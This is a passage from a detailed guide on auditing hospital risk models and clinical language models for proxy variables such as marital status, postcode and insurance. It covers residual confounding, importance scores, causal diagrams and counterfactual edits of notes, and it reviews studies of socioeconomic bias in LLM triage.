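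- 2,280 unmarried patients, of whom 1,920 really have low SES. Their readmissions number 384 + 36 = 420, or 18.4%.
- 2,120 married patients, of whom 1,280 really have low SES. Their readmissions number 256 + 84 = 340, or 16.0%.

Among patients classed as low-SES by postcode, the unmarried return 1.15 times as often as the married. The ratio is the same among those classed as better off, where 12.5% of the unmarried and 10.9% of the married return. Both groups still contain a mix of low-SES and better-off patients. Of the patients classed as low-SES, 84% of the unmarried really have low SES, compared with 60% of the married, so the unmarried return more often.

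Statisticians call this residual confounding. An auditor who saw a ratio of 1.15 after adjusting for postcode might conclude that marital status has signal of its own, and a standard significance test would support the mistake (p is about 0.006 for these numbers). Collecting more patients would only make the p-value smaller. The size of the leftover ratio depends on how often the postcode is wrong:

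| Patients in the wrong SES group | Ratio within groups, proxy hospital | Ratio within groups, signal hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.71–1.75 |
| 10% | 1.08 | 1.84–1.85 |
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.93–1.94 |
| 30% | 1.19–1.20 | 1.99 |
| 50% (no better than chance) | 1.23 | 2.04 |

The bottom row suggests a way to check whether SES could explain a ratio. At the proxy hospital, SES cannot explain a ratio above 1.23, however badly the hospital measures it. The auditor can calculate this limit from a small survey that shows how many unmarried and married patients have low SES and how much low SES raises the risk. Here 57% of unmarried patients and 28% of married patients have low SES, which doubles the risk, so the limit is (1 + 0.57) / (1 + 0.28), or about 1.23. The signal hospital's limit is similar, and its ratio of 1.93 is far above it. A leftover ratio of 1.15 is well below the limit, so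 it could come from either poor measurement of SES or a real signal.

This calculation assumes that the postcode is wrong equally often for married and unmarried patients. If many poor widows live in well-off areas, the leftover ratio could be larger than the table suggests.

*Dangers of residual confounding* describes how imperfect adjustment can support opposite conclusions. Among people of equal cognitive ability, those from better-off families reach higher levels of education, which some researchers have attributed to discrimination against people from poorer families. But among people who reach the same social position, those from better-off families have higher cognitive ability, which by the same reasoning would imply discrimination against the better off. Imperfect adjustment could account for both findings.

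The test also works for causes other than SES. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared how well 117 models performed for patients with different insurance. Within hospitals, the AUC differed significantly between insurance groups in 59 models. However, 81% of the Medicare X-rays came from patients aged 60 or over, compared with 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance. When the researchers compared patients in the same age band at the same hospital, none of the AUC differences was significant.

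Smaller groups explain part of that result, because a difference in AUC then had to exceed roughly 0.107 to be significant. The false positive rates are more informative. After the researchers added age bands, the typical difference in these rates between insurance groups fell from 0.089 to 0.063, while the difference expected by chance rose from 0.020 to 0.054. The remaining difference was only slightly larger than expected by chance, so insurance seems to have been mostly a proxy for age.

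### Retraining without the variable

Retraining shows how much a variable adds to the other predictors in the model. The table gives the AUC for predicting readmission at the two invented hospitals:

| Predictors in the model | Proxy hospital | Signal hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Postcode | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Postcode and marital status | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Correct SES | 0.60 | 0.60 |
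| Correct SES and marital status | 0.60 | 0.64 |

If the model has the correct SES, marital status adds nothing at the proxy hospital and 0.04 at the signal hospital. If the model has only the postcode, marital status adds a little even at the proxy hospital, because being unmarried is further evidence of low SES.

A pure proxy can improve calibration when the hospital measures SES badly. Without marital status, the postcode model at the proxy hospital predicts 613 readmissions among unmarried patients, who actually have 660, and it overestimates readmissions among married patients by the same 47. This doesn't settle whether the hospital should use marital status.

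An unchanged AUC is also hard to interpret. As *Feature Importance* (2023) points out, if two predictors are perfectly correlated, a developer can drop either one without losing accuracy. Suppose a hospital records both marital status and whether the next of kin is a spouse. Removing the first field may not change the AUC because the second contains nearly the same information. The auditor should remove such fields together and also try to predict the deleted field from the remaining predictors.

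The AUC can stay the same while predictions change for particular groups. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained two neural networks on 376,211 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV to predict whether staff would admit the patient. Both used age, sex, vital signs, urgency, time and mode of arrival, and the patient's main complaint, but only one also used race. The researchers gave both networks the same starting weights and batches of data, and repeated the training 50 times, so that chance differences in training would not look like an effect of race.

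The AUC was 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it, and overall accuracy did not change. But adding race raised the average predicted chance of admission by 1.9 percentage points for White patients and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. Sensitivity, the share of admitted patients whom the model identified, moved in the same directions:

| Patients | Admitted in the full data | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race |
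|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.4% | 0.647 | 0.654 |
| Black | 28.6% | 0.535 | 0.432 |
| Hispanic | 25.0% | 0.489 | 0.389 |

The researchers also took a version of the data with equal numbers in each group and shuffled the race labels before running the model. The differences for Black and Hispanic patients then almost disappeared, which confirms that the race field caused the changes in prediction.

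Among Black patients in the validation data, the model with race correctly identified about 735 fewer admissions than the model without it, but it also raised about 774 fewer false alarms. Adding race slightly improved accuracy for Black and Hispanic patients. The model had learned that staff admitted these patients less often. Because admission is a staff decision, part of the difference may have come from unequal treatment. If so, the label is biased and the model with race reproduces that bias more closely. The study had no income data, so it cannot show how far race was standing in for SES.

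An auditor checking marital status should therefore compare the two versions' predictions for married, widowed, divorced and never-married patients, as well as their overall AUC.

### Why importance scores are a poor shortcut

Retraining takes time, so developers often rank the predictors instead. In the emergency-admission study, race made only a modest contribution by SHAP, well behind the main complaint, age and urgency. Developers could not tell from this ranking that sensitivity fell by about ten points for two groups of patients.

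Importance scores have a more basic problem when predictors are correlated. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines three kinds of importance. Marginal importance is how much a predictor improves on a model with no predictors. Conditional importance is how much it adds once all the others are in the model. Shapley importance, which uses the same idea as SHAP, is the average amount it adds across every order in which the predictors could enter the model.

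With only two predictors there are two orders. Let v be the variance in readmission that a set of predictors explains. The Shapley importance of marital status is then:

½ × v(marital status) + ½ × [v(both) − v(SES measure)]

At the proxy hospital, this gives the following results, with the variances multiplied by 10,000:

| | With correct SES | With postcode |
|---|---|---|
| v(SES measure) | 24.0 | 8.4 |
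| v(marital status) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| v(both) | 24.0 | 9.4 |
| Conditional importance of marital status | 0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley importance of marital status | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Share of total Shapley importance | 4% | 16% |

Marital status has no effect within SES groups at this hospital, yet it receives 4% of the credit. Its share rises to 16% for the same patients when the hospital replaces the correct SES measure with the postcode. An auditor who saw only the 16% could not tell whether marital status had an effect or the hospital measured SES poorly.

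Some versions of SHAP can assign importance to a predictor that the model does not use. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) gives an example in which two predictors have correlation ρ, but only the first, with coefficient β, affects the model's output. Under a conditional version of SHAP, the first predictor has an importance of (1 − 3ρ²/4)β² and the unused one has ρ²β²/4. With ρ = 0.95 and β = 1, these are 0.32 and 0.23. A marital-status field that the model did not use could therefore look important if it were closely correlated with a field that the model used.

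Rankings can also change when a developer retrains the same model on the same data with a different random seed. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that when predictors are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect each model faithfully, stay stable across retraining and put every predictor in order. If a proxy and another predictor are closely correlated and about equally important, an audit of a single model will flag the proxy roughly half the time. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

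The coin-flip result occurs only when two predictors are closely correlated and similarly important. At the invented hospitals, the correlation between marital status and low SES is only 0.30, so the problem is more likely to affect two measures of area deprivation than marital status and income. It is unclear how large a difference in importance prevents the problem, because the paper's simulations conflict. When two predictors have a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, their order reverses 48% of the time in one set of results and never in another.

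Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 versions of the model with different seeds, averaging the scores, and treating predictors as tied when their order keeps changing. This makes the ranking more stable but does not show what marital status is a proxy for.

### Replacing the variable with a direct measure

The auditor can also replace marital status with a direct measure of SES, which should predict better if marital status is only a proxy. In the retraining table, correct SES predicts better than marital status at the proxy hospital but only equally well at the signal hospital.

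A good direct measure of socioeconomic status is hard to find. Even a simple question can produce errors. *Validity of self-reported educational level in the Tromsø Study* warns that people misreport their education, which weakens any adjustment that relies on their answers. Most hospitals have only area-level data.

Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, tested area data on 42,665 adult intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV who stayed in hospital for at least three days. They linked each patient's zip code to three public databases that describe US counties. The largest had 1,327 measures on topics such as income, education and transport. They trained three types of model to predict death in hospital, unplanned readmission within 30 days and death within a year.

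The social data did not improve the AUC for the general population on any of the three tasks. For readmission, the researchers also repeated the test on 13,324 hospital patients in All of Us, a US research programme that links health records to surveys:

| Predictors | AUC, MIMIC-IV | AUC, All of Us |
|---|---|---|
| Area social data only | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Structured health records only | 0.67 | 0.60 |
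| Both | 0.67 | 0.60 |

This is good evidence that adding county data to a hospital model is unlikely to raise its AUC, but much weaker evidence that SES does not matter. The researchers used county averages to protect patients' privacy, and included only people with Massachusetts zip codes. Massachusetts has 14 counties, and Boston lies within one of them, so rich and poor patients from the city would have had almost the same values. The All of Us data came from more varied places but had only seven social measures, for large areas whose zip codes share the same first three digits.

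The social data sometimes improved other measures. Adding one of the databases to the full health records lowered the false positive rate for readmission from 0.35 to 0.27, but the model identified fewer of the patients who did return. Calibration also improved, though from a poor starting point. Only 6% of patients were readmitted, yet the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.39 before the improvement and 0.35 after it.

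The researchers also looked at all diabetic patients and at four subgroups (Black, female, over 75 and non-English-speaking). Across all combinations of data and task, they made 405 comparisons of calibration, false positive rate and sensitivity. Adding social data significantly improved the result in 19 comparisons and significantly worsened it in 14. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about 20 significant differences. Patients over 75 had the most promising results, with five improvements and one deterioration, while Black patients had seven of each. Some of the gains may be real, but a hospital could not reliably predict from this study which of its patients would benefit.

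The social data were more useful for finding where the model made mistakes. False positive rates for readmission were higher among patients from areas with low household incomes, heavy use of public transport and less schooling.

Data on individuals should be more informative, if the fields record what their names suggest. A polysocial risk score combines several social factors into one estimate of risk. In *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction*, Gou, Hu and colleagues (2026) took a score designed for people with type 2 diabetes and adapted it to 17,857 adults in primary care at University of Florida Health. The score used 13 predictors, including marital status, housing, insurance and financial constraints, but no clinical data. Within a year, 747 of the patients (4.2%) were hospitalized.

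The original score did worse than guessing on these patients, with an AUC of about 0.4. After the researchers retrained it on 70% of the local data, the AUC reached 0.671. Among the 1% of patients with the highest scores, 15.1% went into hospital, compared with 0.9% of the lowest-scoring tenth. The most influential predictors, measured by SHAP, were age, food insecurity, marital status and financial constraints.

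That ranking seems to show that social hardship drives the predictions, but the data do not support this reading:

| Field | What the records contained |
|---|---|
| Food insecurity | "Nourished/well-developed" for 96.3% of patients; "unknown" for the rest |
| Financial constraints | Present for 93.0% |
| Insurance | The same value for 99.9% |
| Marital status | "Other" for 64.6% |
| Drug use | "Unknown" for everyone |

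No patient was recorded as food insecure. The "food insecurity" field could only distinguish patients described as well nourished from patients with no such description, so its influence may reflect the care process. Marital status has a similar problem, because nearly two-thirds of patients were in a category that could include missing answers. Replacing marital status with the "food insecurity" field would therefore not test whether marital status stands in for hardship.

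The score's fairness results need the same scrutiny. The version with the highest AUC missed almost the same share of hospitalisations among Black and White patients (a ratio of 1.000), but that share was 99.8%. Gou and colleagues later chose a cut-off that found 32% of hospitalisations, and about one in ten of the patients it flagged were hospitalised.

### Drawing a causal diagram

The first four tests measure associations. To decide what those associations mean, the auditor draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. For marital status and readmission, the diagram might have these routes, among others:

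1. A spouse provides help at home, which prevents some readmissions.
2. A second income pays for medicines and transport, which also prevents some.
3. Low SES makes people less likely to marry and more likely to fall ill.
4. Doctors offer unmarried patients less treatment, so they do worse.

The second and third routes both link marital status with SES, but in opposite causal directions, which affects how to read the within-group test. If low SES makes people less likely to marry, comparing patients with the same income removes confounding. If marriage raises income, the same comparison also removes part of marriage's effect, so the auditor may underestimate it. Both are probably true to some extent. Income from before the marriage would help separate them, but hospitals almost never have it.

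The auditor then asks the people responsible for the decision which routes it may use, because the answer depends on the programme's purpose and can't be settled by measuring accuracy. A programme that offers home visits has good reason to use the first route, and may also want to use the second if nurses can arrange transport or cheaper medicines. A hospital that rations rehabilitation places by expected recovery would find the fourth route hard to defend, because using it would compound the earlier undertreatment.

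Software can suggest the arrows in a causal diagram from the data, but its suggestions need checking. *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction* (Hou, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) compared the importance of clinical variables in a prediction model with their estimated causal strength. The two were strongly correlated, but the importance scores did not distinguish causes of heart failure from its effects. One of the study's two methods for finding causes also assumes no unmeasured common causes, which is unlikely to hold in hospital data without a good measure of socioeconomic status.

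The Florida study also produced a causal diagram, which differed from the SHAP ranking. Food insecurity and financial constraints had no link to hospitalisation in the diagram, while employment, which had a smaller SHAP score, had a direct link. Gou and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difference between prediction and causation. But employment was "other" for 95.1% of patients, and the researchers took some of the remaining values from clinical notes. The direct link may therefore reflect which patients had work mentioned in their notes.

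### Poor access to care makes the clinical data less complete

The diagram also needs an arrow from SES to the clinical predictors. If people with little money delay appointments or skip tests, their records contain fewer diagnoses and results, and a model may treat a missing diagnosis as a sign of good health.

Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, compared the conditions that 134,513 All of Us participants reported with those in their health records. In the previous year, 42.9% of participants had had trouble affording care and 34.6% had delayed it. For 29 of 37 conditions, the diagnosis was missing significantly more often for people in either group than for people with standard access. Among participants who reported high blood pressure, 47% of those with worse access had no record of it, compared with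 41% of those with standard access. For depression, the figures were 64% and 60%.

These gaps are modest, and patients sometimes misreport their conditions, but the direction is consistent with other evidence. Razzano summarises a study of children with asthma in which 41% of those with lower SES had missing records, compared with 24% of those with higher SES.

Incomplete records complicate the proxy tests in two ways. First, diagnoses and blood results also contain information about SES, so removing every administrative variable from a model would not remove that information. Second, an administrative variable may add accuracy because it partly makes up for missing diagnoses. If neither of two patients has a recorded history of heart disease but one has seldom been able to afford a doctor, the lack of a record is weaker evidence that this patient doesn't have the disease. Insurance might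 therefore improve the prediction even if it had no other connection with the outcome.

Zink and colleagues also trained a model to predict new diagnoses of type 2 diabetes within two years, using data from 52,046 participants with no record of the disease. The AUC did not differ significantly between access groups, but the model identified 66.4% of new cases among people with standard access, compared with 58.2% among those who had trouble affording care and 57.0% among those who had delayed it. Some cases in the last two groups may also have gone undiagnosed, which would make the label incomplete as well.

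The researchers tried two remedies. Adding a variable for whether each person had standard access helped only slightly, and only for people who had delayed care. Adding participants' self-reported conditions raised sensitivity from 58.2% to 69.4% for people who had trouble affording care, and it greatly narrowed or closed the gaps between groups. Only about 310 people in the sample developed diabetes, so the size of the improvement is less certain than the paper's narrow confidence intervals suggest. A hospital could try the same approach on a small scale by asking patients about their existing conditions at admission and checking whether marital status or insurance still improves the model once those conditions are included.

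## Testing models that read clinical notes

Even after a hospital deletes the marital-status field, a language model that reads whole notes may still find "lives alone", "wife at bedside" or "awaiting placement" in the text. Masking such phrases helps only partly, as the spine-surgery study found when it masked words about discharge.

Language models can also infer one social detail from others. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) turned the social histories of 958 French hospital patients into lists of facts and rewrote job titles to cover both sexes. Nine language models then rated each patient from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 meaning uncertain. Most models associated manual workers with men and homemakers with women. Being married or in a relationship strongly influenced only one model, Qwen2.5-7B.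 The researchers asked the models to guess and measured how far their ratings differed from "uncertain", so the study shows that models will infer a missing detail when asked. It does not show that they do so when they predict readmission.

### Errors when a model extracts social history

Some hospitals may use a language model to turn notes into fields that a risk model uses as predictors. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this step by having models read social histories from MIMIC and classify each patient's drug use as current, past, or none/unknown. The false positive rate is the share of patients with no recorded drug use whom the model labelled as current or past users.

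| Model and method | False positives, notes that record drinking | False positives, other notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, instructions only | 66.2% | 28.8% |
| The same, with three worked examples | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| The same, with up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% |
| The same, with a warning not to assume | 40.7% | 5.4% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before extra training | 73.1% | 37.4% |
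| Llama 3.1 8B, after training on similar notes | 32.4% | 12.2% |

Notes that recorded smoking showed the same pattern. Every fix helped, but even with the best ones, about a third of the drinkers with no recorded drug use still had a false entry.

The researchers also deleted the mentions of alcohol, which lowered the first model's rate from 66.2% to 55.2%. The mentions caused some of the errors, but deleting them closed only 11 points of a 37-point gap. Other wording in those notes probably explains much of the rest.

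The first model made this error for 74 of the 104 men who drank (71.2%) and 22 of the 41 women (53.7%). These groups are small, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and Qwen-72B made the error more often for women. Sakib and colleagues tested only open models, which their developers have since replaced with newer generations. A hospital that still runs one of the tested models should assume the problem remains, and a hospital with a newer model needs to repeat the test.

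### How to run a counterfactual edit

For a social detail in a note, a counterfactual edit takes six steps:

1. Choose real cases, including short and untidy notes, and freeze each note as it stood at the moment of prediction.
2. Write two versions that differ in one social detail, such as "lives alone" and "lives with husband". Keep the original as well.
3. Check that symptoms, test results, diagnoses and treatments are the same in both.
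4. Run each version several times, with the same instructions and settings, to measure random variation.
5. Compare the recommendations, recording the direction of each change.
6. Add a clinical fact that should change the answer, to confirm that the model is paying attention to additions at all.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) followed much of this procedure with ten open models and 352 real emergency visits by children. The models rated urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The researchers added one line to each note, such as the family's insurance status, and told the models to ignore such information. They ran the same test set five times. One model gave the same rating in all five runs for only 3.7% of cases, so they dropped it from the rest of the audit.

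The table shows how often an added line changed the rating that Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, gave to the original note:

| Added line | Rated less urgent | Rated more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% |
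| No insurance | 14.5% | 5.1% |

In the table, the two housing lines each changed about 18% of ratings but pushed them in opposite directions, so an auditor who only counted changes would have missed the difference. Even the line about stable housing changed many ratings. Step 2 therefore calls for two edited versions, because a comparison with the original note alone would mix the effect of homelessness with the effect of mentioning housing at all. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) also pairs a positive and a negative wording for each of its 32 variables.

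Larger models did not give more stable ratings. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, changed its rating after 56.8% of the socioeconomic edits, compared with 16.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had trained further on triage cases changed its rating after 5.1%. This version still responded to relevant additions, raising the urgency of every case when the added line said that the child was having a seizure.

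### Separating the edit from random variation

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs on an identical note can disagree. Suppose a model recommends a home visit in 70% of runs on the original note and 40% of runs on the edited one. If the auditor takes one run of each, they will disagree 54% of the time:

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

But two runs on the original note would disagree 42% of the time, and two on the edited note 48%, an average of 45%. The edit therefore adds only 9 percentage points of disagreement. If p and q are the probabilities of a given answer on the original and edited notes, the extra disagreement is (p − q)², here 0.3² = 0.09. The change in probability, 30 points, is a better measure of the effect than the share of answers that flipped.

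Ten runs per version would not establish this effect in a single patient, because a difference between 7 and 4 recommendations out of 10 could easily be due to chance. The auditor needs to test many patients as well as repeat the runs.

Aljohani and colleagues turned off the randomness, which makes most models give the same answer to the same prompt every time. In a borderline case, though, the answer may still change after any small change in wording. The auditor can measure this by adding an irrelevant line, such as a preference for morning appointments, and counting how many answers change. A social detail matters only if it changes more answers than the irrelevant line does, or shifts them consistently in one direction.

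### Where edits go wrong

The 81-year-old woman with a broken hip shows how hard it can be to change one thing. Suppose an auditor wants a version of her note in which she lives with her husband, and the original contains these phrases:

| Phrase | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| "Lives alone" | This is the detail to change |
| "Widowed" | It contradicts the edited note unless the auditor changes it too |
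| "Neighbour found her six hours after the fall" | It suggests that she lives alone, but hours on the floor can also damage muscle and kidneys |
| "Awaiting placement" | Staff may have reached this conclusion partly because she lives alone |

If the auditor changes only "lives alone" to "lives with her husband", the note contradicts itself, because it still describes the patient as widowed. The model's output may change because of the contradiction, or the model may still use "widowed", in which case the test will understate how much it relies on her home life. Changing both phrases makes the note more coherent, but the auditor can't tell which phrase mattered. Both versions are worth running and reporting separately.

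The six hours on the floor have to stay because they are a clinical fact, even though they make the version with a husband slightly odd. The auditor could avoid "awaiting placement" by using a note written before staff reached that conclusion.

Some researchers use software to screen for implausible edits. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models wrote their own edits, making the smallest realistic change that would lead to a different answer, such as doubling a patient's weight in a question about a drug dose. An automated judge rated how plausible each edit was, and the study classed some edits as too dramatic or circular. Such a check can catch contradictions, such as a note that describes a patient as homeless but says she is going home to her flat. Clinicians should judge whether two plausible notes describe the same clinical need, but some studies skip this step. *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring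 Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (2026) assumed that the right answer stayed the same across its versions of each case, and lists the lack of physician review as a limitation.

An added line also stands out more than the same fact would in a real note. "Housing: homeless" at the end of a case may affect the model's output more than a mention of a shelter halfway through a long social history.

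### One added detail in emergency triage

Most edits to a clinical note can show that a model's answer changed, but not whether it got worse. A study led by Philip Jarrett in *npj Digital Medicine* addressed this by using patients whose outcomes were known. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the study used records from emergency departments at Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. It paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, but only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. Three open-source language models were tested on choosing which patient was more likely to get worse and should have priority. Given neutral clinical information, all three chose correctly at rates well above chance.

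The researchers then added a detail to the summary of the patient who later deteriorated. If the model switched to the other patient, the detail had made its answer worse. They ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail, according to Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*:

| Added detail | Effect |
|---|---|
| Frequent emergency visits | Harmful switches in every model and dataset, in up to 9.4% of comparisons |
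| Psychiatric history | Harmful switches in up to 9.5% of comparisons |
| Stigmatising wording in place of neutral wording | 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harm |
| Race, language or insurance | No consistent harmful shift |

The frequent-visit result is the most relevant to administrative variables, because hospitals routinely record past visits and many risk models use them. In the Texas readmission model, each emergency visit in the past year slightly raised the predicted risk, but the language models gave patients lower priority for visiting often. Readmission and sudden deterioration are different outcomes, but underestimating the risk to frequent visitors would be dangerous in either case.

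The wording result is harder to interpret because some of the paired phrases differ in their clinical facts as well as their tone. One pair compares "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A patient who injected heroin that day faces different immediate risks from one on maintenance therapy. The pair doesn't isolate the effect of stigmatizing language, although a model that switches away from the patient who deteriorated is still making an error.

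The added details were also not true of the real patients, so the outcome shows what happened to someone without the added heroin use, and nobody can know what would have happened with it. Alexander also notes that the models compared two patients at a time instead of ranking a full waiting room, that both hospitals were academic centres, and that results varied greatly between models. The insurance result is reassuring for these models but does not show how others would behave.

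### Studies that vary housing, income and insurance

The largest of the earlier studies gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million responses. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further testing for low-income patients. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often directed patients labelled as unhoused to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment, and the patterns were consistent across all nine models. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that changing the instructions reduced bias in 67% of cases for one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

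Members of the same team later tested GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, on 500 emergency cases with 32 labels (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025, *New Model, Old Risks*). They found no improvement over GPT-4o and worse results on several measures. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 too, so neither result describes its current models, but the retest shows that a newer model is not necessarily fairer.

Two related studies applied the method to particular specialties. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 100 invented cases with 33 patient descriptions and ran every combination ten times. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 100 cases but ran each combination once.

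*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a study from China, tested Qwen-turbo, Ernie-lite-8k and Baichuan2-turbo on 19 cases. It varied sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance in all 32 combinations, with 25 runs of each. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool soon after its launch in January 2026, using 60 cases under 16 conditions. Some versions of the cases mentioned trouble with insurance, transport or work.

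| Study | Detail | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | Homeless, compared with no label | Mental health referral 7.7 points lower |
| Tessler and colleagues | Low income, compared with no label | Brain imaging 4.0 points higher |
| Levartovsky and colleagues | Black and unhoused, compared with no label | Mental health assessment, odds ratio 1.63 |
| Levartovsky and colleagues | Low income, compared with no label | Mental health assessment, odds ratio 1.49 |
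| Liu and colleagues | Insured, compared with uninsured | Referral elsewhere 4.5 points lower |
| Liu and colleagues | High income, compared with low | Referral elsewhere 0.8 points lower |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Barriers to care, compared with none | No significant effect on urgency; odds ratios 0.51 and 1.63 in two tests |

Homelessness made a mental health referral less likely for dizziness but more likely for stomach and bowel complaints. A hospital therefore cannot correct for homelessness with one fixed adjustment and has to test the model on the kinds of cases it treats. In the dizziness study, the differences were largest when the diagnosis was ambiguous and smaller when the case information was clearer. Evidence on income and imaging is also mixed, since Liu and colleagues found no significant difference.

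The ChatGPT Health result leaves open whether barriers to care have an effect. The 95% confidence intervals ran from 0.13 to 1.95 and from 0.73 to 3.64, so a large effect in either direction is possible. Recommendations did change with another kind of social information. When the case said that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the share of borderline cases in which the recommendation shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Real notes often contain a relative's opinion, so phrases like "wife says he is always like this" are worth testing separately.

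None of these effects was measured for marital status alone. An auditor who wants to know how a model responds to "widowed" will have to edit marital status in the notes and compare the model's outputs.

### Deciding whether a changed answer is justified

A model's answer can rightly change when the note describes a different home situation. The discharge plan for the woman with the broken hip should depend on whether she has a husband at home, because if she lives alone, someone should ask how she will manage the stairs and who will bring her food. Her diagnosis and her need for pain relief should stay the same either way.

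Clinicians should decide which changes are appropriate before they see the model's answers, because a fluent explanation can make almost any change seem reasonable. For "lives alone", their decisions might look like this:

| Recommendation | Should "lives alone" change it? |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | No, if the clinical facts are the same |
| Urgency on arrival | No |
| Surgery and pain relief | No |
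| Overnight stay after a head injury | Possibly, because nobody at home can watch for deterioration |
| Discharge plan | Yes, by adding a check on help at home |
| Predicted risk of readmission | Depends on what the hospital will use the score for |

Each social detail needs its own table. Homelessness raises the chance of some infections, so it can legitimately affect which diagnoses a doctor considers. Aljohani and colleagues similarly treat a change caused by insurance or income as potential bias, but leave details such as a recent hospital stay or safety concerns at home for clinical review. Qwen2.5-7B raised the urgency of 33% of the children's cases in response to safety concerns, and doing so may sometimes be right.

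Reviewers will not always want identical answers to paired questions. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders judged that in 91% of cases the answers should not differ. Counting every difference as bias would have been wrong for some of the remaining 9%.

The auditor uses the clinicians' table to look for unjustified changes, changes in the wrong direction, and cases where the plan should have changed but didn't. Suppose "lives alone" changes the discharge plan in 60% of cases and the diagnosis in 4%, while an irrelevant line changes the diagnosis in 3%. Most of the 4% is then instability, which is a fault in the model but not evidence of bias against people who live alone. Clinicians should read each changed discharge plan, because "arrange a home visit" and "send to a nursing home" would both count as changes, although the second moves the patient out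 of her home.

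## Measuring who gains and who loses when the score is used

A hospital can use an accurate prediction about widowed patients to give them help at home or to deny them rehabilitation places. An auditor therefore has to identify the decision the score triggers, then count who gets the help and who is harmed by the errors.

### Case managers at the University of Chicago

In UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*, Marshall Chin, a professor of health-care ethics, describes a near miss at his own hospital. He had already written about it in a 2018 journal article with data scientists from Google. The hospital's analytics group wanted to shorten stays, so it built a model to identify patients who were likely to leave early. Those patients would get a case manager to remove anything that might delay their discharge. The plan made some sense, because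 a bed is wasted when a patient is well enough to leave on the third day but has no transport.

The first version of the model used clinical data. Adding the patient's zip code made it more accurate, because people from poor or predominantly African American neighbourhoods tended to stay longer in hospital. But it would also have made those people less likely to get a case manager, and the extra help would have gone to a mostly white, better-educated and more affluent group. Chin argues that it should have gone to patients at greater social risk.

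The analysts noticed this before the harm occurred and, according to Chin, were "horrified". They took the problem to the hospital's director of diversity, equity and inclusion and to its diversity and equity committee. They then pushed for formal equity checks when algorithms are developed, and for ways to use machine learning to reduce inequality. Chin does not say how much accuracy the zip codes had added.

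The zip codes may have partly predicted delays that a case manager could prevent. *Racial disparities in length of stay among severely ill patients* matched patients on their condition at arrival, how busy the hospital was, whether they went straight to intensive care and whether they died in hospital. Black patients with sepsis stayed 1.26 days longer than matched White patients (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.84), and those with acute respiratory failure stayed 0.97 days longer (0.05 to 1.89). Differences in illness that the matching missed could explain part of the gap, but so could slower transfers to other facilities. If slower transfers are the cause, a long predicted stay is a reason to send a case manager.

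### Twenty places and forty patients

An invented example shows how much the choice of target matters. Two areas each have 20 patients who are clinically ready to leave hospital. Discharge is delayed for two patients in the richer area and eight in the poorer one. The hospital has 20 case-manager places and knows only each patient's postcode.

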